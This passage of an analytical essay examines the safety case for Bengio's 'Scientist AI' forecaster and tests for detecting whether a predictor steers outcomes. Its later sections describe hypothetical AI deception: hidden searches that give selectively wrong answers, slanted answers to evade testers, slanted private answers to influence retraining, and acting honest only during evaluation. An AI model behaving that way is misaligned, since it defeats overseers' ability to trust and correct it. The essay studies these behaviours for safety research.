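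The theorem only requires C_bad to be finite. If C_bad were a billion in this example, the bound would be 100%, and the theorem would be true but useless. The safety case therefore depends on how large two numbers are. Nobody has measured either one, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
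| The dangerous share is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given a finite C_bad |
| R_shell is small | Argued |
| C_bad is small | Argued |
| Enough training brings the predictor close to the posterior | Assumed |
| The guardrail would be adequate if it used the posterior itself | Assumed |

The last assumption is substantial, because the guardrail checks each release separately. If each of 100 releases raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05, every one would pass a guardrail that allows a rise of 1. If the effects add up, the total rise is 5, which takes a 1% risk to about 60%. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume that the whole series of releases is safe.

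*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The first working versions may not meet those assumptions. In an interview recorded before the paper came out, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to an early prototype.

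### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes coordination. Bengio illustrated this with the board game Go in his 2025 talk. If only one move in 100 is good enough at each turn, and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, random play succeeds with a probability of 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Specifying a winning way to play therefore takes about 664 bits. Bengio uses the number of bits as a measure of agency, and says that predictors with a high score fill an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

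The 2026 paper has a similar example in which the predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. Suppose this harm requires the predictor to pass a harmful reply as safe 100 times in each user's conversations, or 10,000 times in total. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

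The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. Bengio and colleagues call the figures illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a neural network uses the same parameters for many questions, so one fault can produce thousands of related errors. If one predictor in 1,000 had a blind spot for slow emotional manipulation, and that blind spot caused all 10,000 errors, at least one predictor in 1,000 would be dangerous.

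An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. Predictors in the same band have about the same total error but spread it differently over the questions. Suppose errors can vary independently on a million questions, and harm requires at least 1% of the total squared error to fall on a particular thousand of them. If the errors point in a random direction, those thousand questions receive 0.1% on average, and the probability that they receive at least 1% is below 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰. Now suppose the network's answers are so correlated that errors can vary in only 1,000 independent directions, one of which concerns harm. The proportions are the same, but the same formula gives an upper bound on the probability of only about one in 1,100. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that harmful errors can be far less rare if they line up with the directions in which errors vary most easily.

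In the interview, Bengio described the guarantee more simply, saying that the design protects against anything a randomly initialised network could do only by incredible luck. For a well-trained predictor, the bands restrict the comparison to random networks that happen to have an equally low penalty. Unlike typical random networks, these would be very good predictors too, so the guarantee is less reassuring than his description suggests. Developers can't estimate what share of them is dangerous by sampling, because no practical number of random networks would include even one. Finding many dangerous predictors in a band would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find any would not establish it.

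### A hidden search that makes few mistakes

A trained predictor might contain a search of its own that gives honest answers to almost all questions and wrong answers only where they serve some end. Such errors can add so little to the average penalty that training could easily leave them in place. Suppose questions about harm make up 1% of the training weight, and on one in 1,000 of them the predictor reports a 50% risk as zero. Each of these errors adds 0.25 to the expected quadratic penalty, so the average penalty rises by 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.25, or 0.0000025.

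Bengio and colleagues reply that the search would either appear in the predictor's explanations or require a coordinated pattern of errors. The explanations are ordinary sentences with probabilities attached, and the probabilities must be consistent with one another. Suppose a plan has a 5% chance of leaking a password, and that harm is 90% likely if it does and 1% likely if it doesn't. The total risk of harm is 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 1% = 5.45%. A predictor that puts the risk at 1% contradicts its own answers, and training penalises the contradiction. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long deception harder to sustain.

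The problem of getting a model to report what it knows is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In 2025 Bengio said that his approach did not fully solve it, because the system might fail to report something it knew. He argued that with enough data and computing power its confident answers would still be trustworthy, and people could treat every "unknown" as a reason for caution. The 2026 paper also claims only a partial remedy, since a network may hold beliefs that never appear in the sentences it produces.

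If the explanations reveal nothing, the reply depends on coordinated errors being rare. Random errors would hardly ever fall on the right questions, but a search is the kind of mechanism that would put them there. The probability of danger is then roughly the probability that training builds such a mechanism, and multiplying thousands of small chances doesn't estimate that.

### Harm that needs only a few wrong answers

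The rarity argument weakens quickly as the number of wrong answers needed for a harm falls. If each wrong answer has a 1% chance and they are independent, one predictor in ten billion could cause a harm that needs five, one in 10,000 could cause a harm that needs two, and one in 100 could cause a harm that needs only one.

A single public forecast can do harm. For example, publishing a forecast of 60% could start a run on the bank whose depositors may panic. The guardrail would have to underestimate the forecast's effect badly to let it through, but one such error would be enough.

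Bengio and colleagues restrict their argument to harms that require many wrong answers or very large errors, and LawZero's statement excludes one-off honest mistakes. For other harms, the design relies on wide safety margins and on withholding answers when the predictor is uncertain. These exclusions matter more for forecasts that move markets or elections than for the chatbot, because thousands of people can act on a single forecast.

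### Rare predictors that training might favour

The rarity of dangerous predictors among random networks doesn't by itself show that training will avoid them. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training routinely finds them because the gradient leads towards them. Bengio's 2025 argument about the space of all predictors was open to this objection. The 2026 version partly answers it by comparing predictors with the same penalty, so that a dangerous predictor gains no advantage from its accuracy. C_bad has to account for any remaining bias towards dangerous predictors.

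Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because training can't reliably reach a rare target without a signal that it is getting closer, and their training provides no such signal for harm. Training could gather predictors around a dangerous pattern only if the gradients accidentally contained information about where that pattern lies.

An argument about predictors in general, which predates this design, gives one reason to think they might plan. Reasoning from goals to means works in almost every area, while a rule of thumb works only in its own, so the model that best predicts varied data might be one that plans. A predictor of human behaviour certainly has to represent planning, but Byrnes and his readers disagreed about whether it would itself plan. Consequence-invariance doesn't resolve the disagreement, because a general preference for networks that plan need not favour any particular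 outcome.

The theorem can't rule this out. Suppose R_shell is 10⁻²⁰⁰, as in the Go example, but one training run in 1,000 produces a dangerous planner. The bound still holds if C_bad is at least 10¹⁹⁷. A tiny R_shell is therefore reassuring only if there is a separate reason to believe that C_bad is far smaller than that.

Training noise might help by scattering predictors within a band. In the interview, Bengio listed noise among the properties of training that make the guarantees possible. But according to the paper, the effect of added noise on C_bad still needs theoretical and experimental study.

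### A guardrail that shares the predictor's mistakes

The guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates of harm, so the predictor's mistakes can spoil both a forecast and the check on it. Suppose the predictor wrongly gives the bank a 60% chance of failing and wrongly predicts that depositors will ignore the forecast. It then estimates the same risk whether or not the system releases the forecast. The guardrail calculates a difference of zero and lets the forecast through. Depositors read it and start to withdraw their money.

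This predictor counts as dangerous under the theorem, because the posterior supplies the odds that define danger. But exact posteriors are usually impossible to calculate, so the developers of a real system could not check for danger this way.

In the interview, Bengio answered that the predictor should also estimate how reliable each of its answers is and reject questions on which it is unreliable. This helps only if the estimate shows that the predictor may be wrong about depositors. The paper proves that confident errors become rare as training continues, but the proof assumes that the predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people will ask.

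Bengio said that a separately trained agent could learn to find the guardrail's mistakes, and that a completely adversarial contest would be hopeless because no guardrail is perfect. For future agents, he proposes training the acting part and the guardrail together, and preventing the acting part from exploiting cases where the guardrail is uncertain. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, said it was contradictory to use a model one doesn't trust to monitor itself, and Bengio agreed. The Scientist AI avoids this contradiction only if the separate argument for its honesty succeeds.

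By September 2026 the proposal relied less on a single predictor. Lu and Bengio place the predictor among other safeguards, including conventional software controls and independent verifiers, and describe these as partially independent. The safeguards also need to draw on independent evidence, because a second predictor trained on the same records would probably make the same mistake about depositors. A regulator's own study of past bank runs might expose that mistake.

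### Earlier versions and their critics

Some published criticism of the design addresses the 2025 proposal and does not apply to the 2026 version. For example, one critic objected to the hope that an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself, but that hope is no longer part of the design.

The same critic argued that a system which never acts cannot learn what causes what. Records of other people's experiments weaken this objection, as do general assumptions, such as that causes come before their effects. But it still applies to the response function f. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that records cannot reveal the effect of forecasts if a fixed formula always set them. Suppose, then, that the two theories about donors remain equally probable. The posterior chance of success after a published forecast q is

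0.5 × (0.3 + 0.5q) + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.425 + 0.25q,

and the only forecast that agrees with it is about 56.7%. If donors do follow forecasts, the true chance is then 58.3%. The predictor has been honest about its uncertainty, and the published forecast is still wrong by 1.7 points.

The proposed way to choose among several fixed points has also changed. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing without considering consequences, for example by taking the least committal forecast. For the bank with fixed points at 0%, 50% and 100%, that would be 50%, which gives the bank an even chance of failing. The later paper lets the scaffold choose 0% because it is the least harmful. Ignoring consequences is a safeguard inside the predictor, but it can be a poor way to decide what to publish.

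Wiblin also raised the criticism in the interview that anyone could turn the predictor into an agent by asking how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then taking the one most likely to succeed. The 2025 critic similarly worried that a request for a cure for cancer might return a plan that included building an agent. Bengio accepts that the conversion is possible and wants to use it to build agents with similar guarantees. The 2026 theorem does not cover such agents.

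For example, a site that wanted the fundraising campaign to succeed could ask how likely success would be after each forecast it might publish, and then publish 100%.

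## How to tell which of the two a trained predictor is doing

The arguments about training concern what predictors are likely to learn, but a developer with a finished predictor would rather test it directly. Consequence-invariance is a condition on training and is hard to check from a predictor's behaviour. Other tests look for signs that a predictor chooses forecasts for their effects, in addition to predicting those effects.

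### A test that fails

One test is to change the response function and see whether the forecast changes. Suppose a tester tells the predictor that the fundraising campaign's donors now follow f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p instead of 0.3 + 0.5p. If the forecast changes, the predictor must be taking the forecast's effect on donors into account.

An honest predictor also has to change its forecast, from 60% to 40%, because 60% would no longer be accurate if published. A score-seeker, which publishes whatever forecast has the best expected quadratic score, moves from 100% to 0%. A supporter, which puts the campaign's success first and accuracy second, publishes 100% in both cases. A tester who treated any change as a sign of steering would therefore wrongly flag the honest predictor and miss the supporter.

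The last column of the table adds donors who prefer to help struggling campaigns. In all three cases, the campaign has a 50% chance if nobody reads the forecast.

| Forecaster | f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p | f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p | f(p) = 0.7 − 0.5p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its readers | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Honest | 60% | 40% | 46.7% |
| Score-seeker | 100% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Supporter | 100% | 100% | 0% |

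With enough different response functions, the test does pick out a forecaster that ignores its readers. It can't tell the tester what the others are trying to do. (The tester also has to inform the predictor of each change. If donors changed their habits without the predictor's knowledge, all four forecasts would stay the same.)

### Does adapting make a predictor an agent?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a criterion much like this test. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A mouse that turns right because the cheese is usually there is an agent if it would turn left on learning that the cheese had moved.

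By this rough version, the honest predictor is an agent, because its forecast depends on how donors respond. An example from Kenton and colleagues supports that reading. In it, a recommender system is scored on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, not on real clicks. Earlier work had concluded that such a system has no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that if the developers built the user model from past users' data, the system's recommendations will depend on how recommendations change people's opinions. They take this as a sign that the system is influencing people in a goal-directed way. The honest forecast of 60% depends on donors' responses in the same way, although the predictor has no aim for the donors.

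Their full definition is stricter, and counts an output as a decision only if it stops adapting once its effects have been removed. Suppose the forecast no longer affects the donations or the forecaster's score, and the tester changes the campaign's chance from 40% to 70%. The honest predictor still changes its forecast from 40% to 70%, because it reports its actual estimate. The supporter and the score-seeker have nothing to gain from any forecast, so they have no reason to change theirs. Applied this way, the definition counts the two steering forecasters as agents, but not the honest one.

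That is the right answer, but a real predictor might not fit the description. A trained score-seeker may calculate the best-scoring forecast out of habit, whether or not anyone will score it. Once its forecasts have no effect on donors, that calculation gives 40% and then 70%, the same forecasts the honest predictor gives. A predictor that publishes 100% as soon as it has readers would then count as honest under the definition.

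The answer also depends on whether the system under test includes the process that created it. A thermostat will not adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater would do that. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. The training that produced an honest predictor adapts too, since a scoring rule that encouraged exaggeration would have produced a predictor that exaggerates. In another example from Kenton and colleagues, one part of a learning system, called the critic, predicts the reward from each action and is scored on its accuracy. The critic counts as an agent whose goal is accuracy. If "agent" covers anything optimised for accuracy, then calling a predictor an agent doesn't settle whether it chooses forecasts for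 their effect.

### Holding the outcome fixed

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention instead. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were also guaranteed to bring about that outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would not start the fire if the money were coming anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

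In the original campaign, the score-seeker publishes 100% and the chance of success becomes 80%. If a tester guarantees an 80% chance whatever the forecast, the score-seeker does better by publishing 80%, so it had been publishing 100% to influence donors. The supporter also switches to 80%, since it no longer has to sacrifice accuracy. The honest predictor publishes 60% in the original campaign and still publishes 60% if the tester guarantees a 60% chance, so its influence on donors was a side effect.

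(Performative stability rests on the same comparison.)

Holding the outcome fixed is less effective against a forecaster that chooses between accurate forecasts. Suppose a forecaster wants the bank with panicky depositors to fail, and publishes a 100% chance of failure. If the tester guarantees the failure, 100% is still accurate, so the forecast doesn't change. Ward and colleagues' fuller definition can handle this case because it allows several outcomes to be reasons for an action jointly. If the tester guaranteed both the failure and a perfect score, the forecaster would have no reason left to publish 100%. Guaranteeing the score alone would be enough only for a forecaster that doesn't care about the bank. To run this version on a real predictor, a tester would have to guess the right combination of outcomes and convince the predictor that all of them were guaranteed.

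An AI system's beliefs are hard to examine, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which the tester fixes an outcome and watches whether the system acts differently. They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so it had not been running there to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route.

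They also tried the method on GPT-4, a language model. Told to make the user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user's question already mentioned a banana, but not when the question mentioned an apple. These are single conversations, so they show that the method can be used on a language model, but not how often the method gives the right answer.

One of the conversations shows how it can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive reading of the refusal is that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have made the model recognise what the text was, or may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness.

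A forecasting test could mislead for a similar reason. If a tester tells the honest predictor that the campaign is certain to succeed, its forecast will jump from 60% to 100%, which makes it look as though it had been aiming at success. To avoid this, the tester has to guarantee a 60% chance of success rather than success itself. Ward and colleagues themselves warn that the behavioural version may attribute intentions to any system that adapts.

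### Comparing a forecast with the predictor's own answer about it

Four other tests don't require the tester to guarantee an outcome. No published experiment appears to have used any of them on a trained forecaster with real readers, though some simulations come close.

The simplest way to tell is to ask the predictor how likely success is if the site releases the forecast it has chosen. The table gives the results for the original campaign, assuming that every forecaster knows f and answers truthfully.

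| Forecaster | Published forecast | Its own answer about releasing that forecast | Forecast if nobody will read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its readers | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Honest | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Score-seeker | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Supporter | 100% | 80% | 50% |

A mismatch shows that the predictor would not stand by its forecast after publication, but it doesn't show why. The forecaster that ignores its readers fails the test by five points without steering. The test also can't distinguish the score-seeker from the supporter on this campaign, though the two can be told apart on the weaker one.

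In the Scientist AI, the scaffold produces the match, so a match is little evidence about the predictor. Everything then depends on whether the answers to the interventional queries are right.

Those answers could also be slanted. A predictor that chooses 100% for its effect can also report that publishing 100% would make success certain, and the two figures will match.

A tester can check the predictor's answers by releasing forecasts chosen at random and counting successes. If the true chance of success after a forecast of 100% is 80%, the probability that 20 campaigns in a row all succeed is only about 1%, so a failure would soon disprove the claim of certainty. Smaller biases take more data to detect. Measuring a success rate near 75% with a standard error of 2.5 points takes about 300 campaigns at a single forecast, which a tester will never have for famines or elections.

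### Errors that favour predictable outcomes

If the tester knows f, the direction of a predictor's errors can indicate its motive. When the forecast with the best quadratic score lies strictly between 0% and 100%, the full derivative is zero there:

2(f(p) − p) + (2p − 1)f′(p) = 0.

Rearranging gives the error of the forecast:

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 0.5).

If publishing a higher forecast makes success more likely, f′ is positive, and the score-seeker's forecasts are too high when they are above 50% and too low when they are below it. If publishing a higher forecast makes success less likely, the score-seeker's forecasts are too close to 50%. For example, with the donors who prefer struggling campaigns, the score-seeker publishes 47.5%, but the true chance is then 46.25%.

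The supporter instead errs in whichever direction makes success more likely. Where donors follow the forecast, the supporter is too optimistic about both strong and weak campaigns. An honest predictor also makes errors, but they should not be systematically related to the slope of f.

The test works best when the honest forecast is far from 50%. For the popular campaign with a slope of 0.2 and an honest forecast of 80%, the score-seeker was wrong by eight points. With the same slope and an honest forecast of 55%, it would publish about 56.7% and be wrong by 1.3 points. For more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound on the error also shrinks as the forecast gets closer to giving every outcome the same probability.

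An overconfident predictor also gives forecasts that are too extreme, but it does so even when nobody reads them, and even when a higher forecast would make the event less likely. A mistaken belief about donors is harder to rule out. An honest predictor that overestimates the slope for the original campaign as 0.6 calculates a fixed point of 75% and publishes it, but the true chance is then 67.5%. Its error leans towards the more predictable outcome, as a score-seeker's would. However, when asked what the chance would be if 75% were released, it answers 75%. The two tests together can therefore separate an honest mistake from score-seeking, provided that the score-seeker doesn't slant its answers.

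Hudson's simulation of conditional forecasts came nearest to running this test. Falling accuracy across all actions revealed which model had learned to influence decisions. Hudson could measure this only because the simulation supplied the true probabilities for actions that nobody took, which a real record would not contain. Krueger and colleagues' tests also detect learners that benefit from changing their later data, but they detect only the behaviour, not whether the learner understands it.

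### Patterns in the choice of fixed point

A predictor that steers only by choosing among fixed points makes no systematic errors and is always self-consistent, so to detect the steering, a tester would have to look at which fixed points it chooses.

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example of a possible bank run with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected quadratic score, −0.09. If a predictor published only accurate forecasts and chose among them by score, the score would not favor either of these two. So if it kept choosing 90% in cases like this, the tester should suspect that something other than the score was affecting its choice. To test whether a predictor favors more predictable outcomes, the tester needs events whose fixed points differ in predictability, such as 30% and 90%.

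A single choice can't prove whether a predictor is choosing forecasts for their effect. Bengio and colleagues suggest that intention can be detected statistically, because it reliably produces outcomes that behaviour without an aim would almost never reach. Suppose a tester asks 20 unrelated questions, each with two fixed points. If the predictor's choices were like coin tosses, the chance of it picking the more predictable fixed point 16 or more times would be about 0.6%.

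An honest predictor's choice among fixed points need not be random, though. A solver that tries every percentage from 0% upwards always returns the lowest fixed point. The tester can detect this by asking each question twice, once for the probability that the bank fails and once for the probability that it survives. The solver returns the lowest number each time, which means a low risk of failure under the first wording and a high one under the second. A predictor that chooses its forecasts to make the bank fail gives the high risk under both.

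Training with the stop-gradient drives forecasts for the original bank away from 50% and towards certainty, even though nothing rewards predictability. A tester who saw only the results might conclude that the predictor preferred predictable outcomes. A fair comparison would use only fixed points at which training can settle.

A goal that nobody has thought of is harder to test for. Ten questions with two fixed points each allow 1,024 sequences of choices, so a tester who tries a thousand unrelated goals should expect about one to fit perfectly by chance. Naming the goal in advance, or confirming it on fresh questions, guards against such chance matches. Neither helps if the goal concerns only a few events, because the predictor's choices on unrelated questions would show no pattern.

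### Forecasts that nobody will read

A tester can also tell the predictor that nobody will read its forecast. All four forecasters in the table above then give 50% for the original campaign. If the forecast will be published, the honest predictor has to move ten points from there to remain correct, while the score-seeker and the supporter move fifty. The size of the difference is therefore more informative than whether there is one, since even an honest predictor's forecast can change when it has readers.

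Private questions may be more useful for getting honest answers to interventional queries. An answer that donors never see can't influence them, so neither the score-seeker nor the supporter gains donations by slanting it. The tester could privately ask how likely success would be after each possible release, work out the fixed point from the answers, and compare it with the forecast the predictor publishes when it has readers. The two sets of questions should differ only in the statement about readers, because any other change of wording could also change the answer.

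All this depends on the predictor believing the statement, and the statement isn't quite true, because the tester reads the answers. The tester can wait until the campaign is over to read them, so that they can't affect its result. But the answers may still affect whether the developers release the predictor or retrain it, so a supporter that cares about future campaigns would have a reason to slant its private answers too.

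A predictor might also recognise that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and behave differently. Such a predictor could publish 60% during the tests and 100% once real donors were reading.
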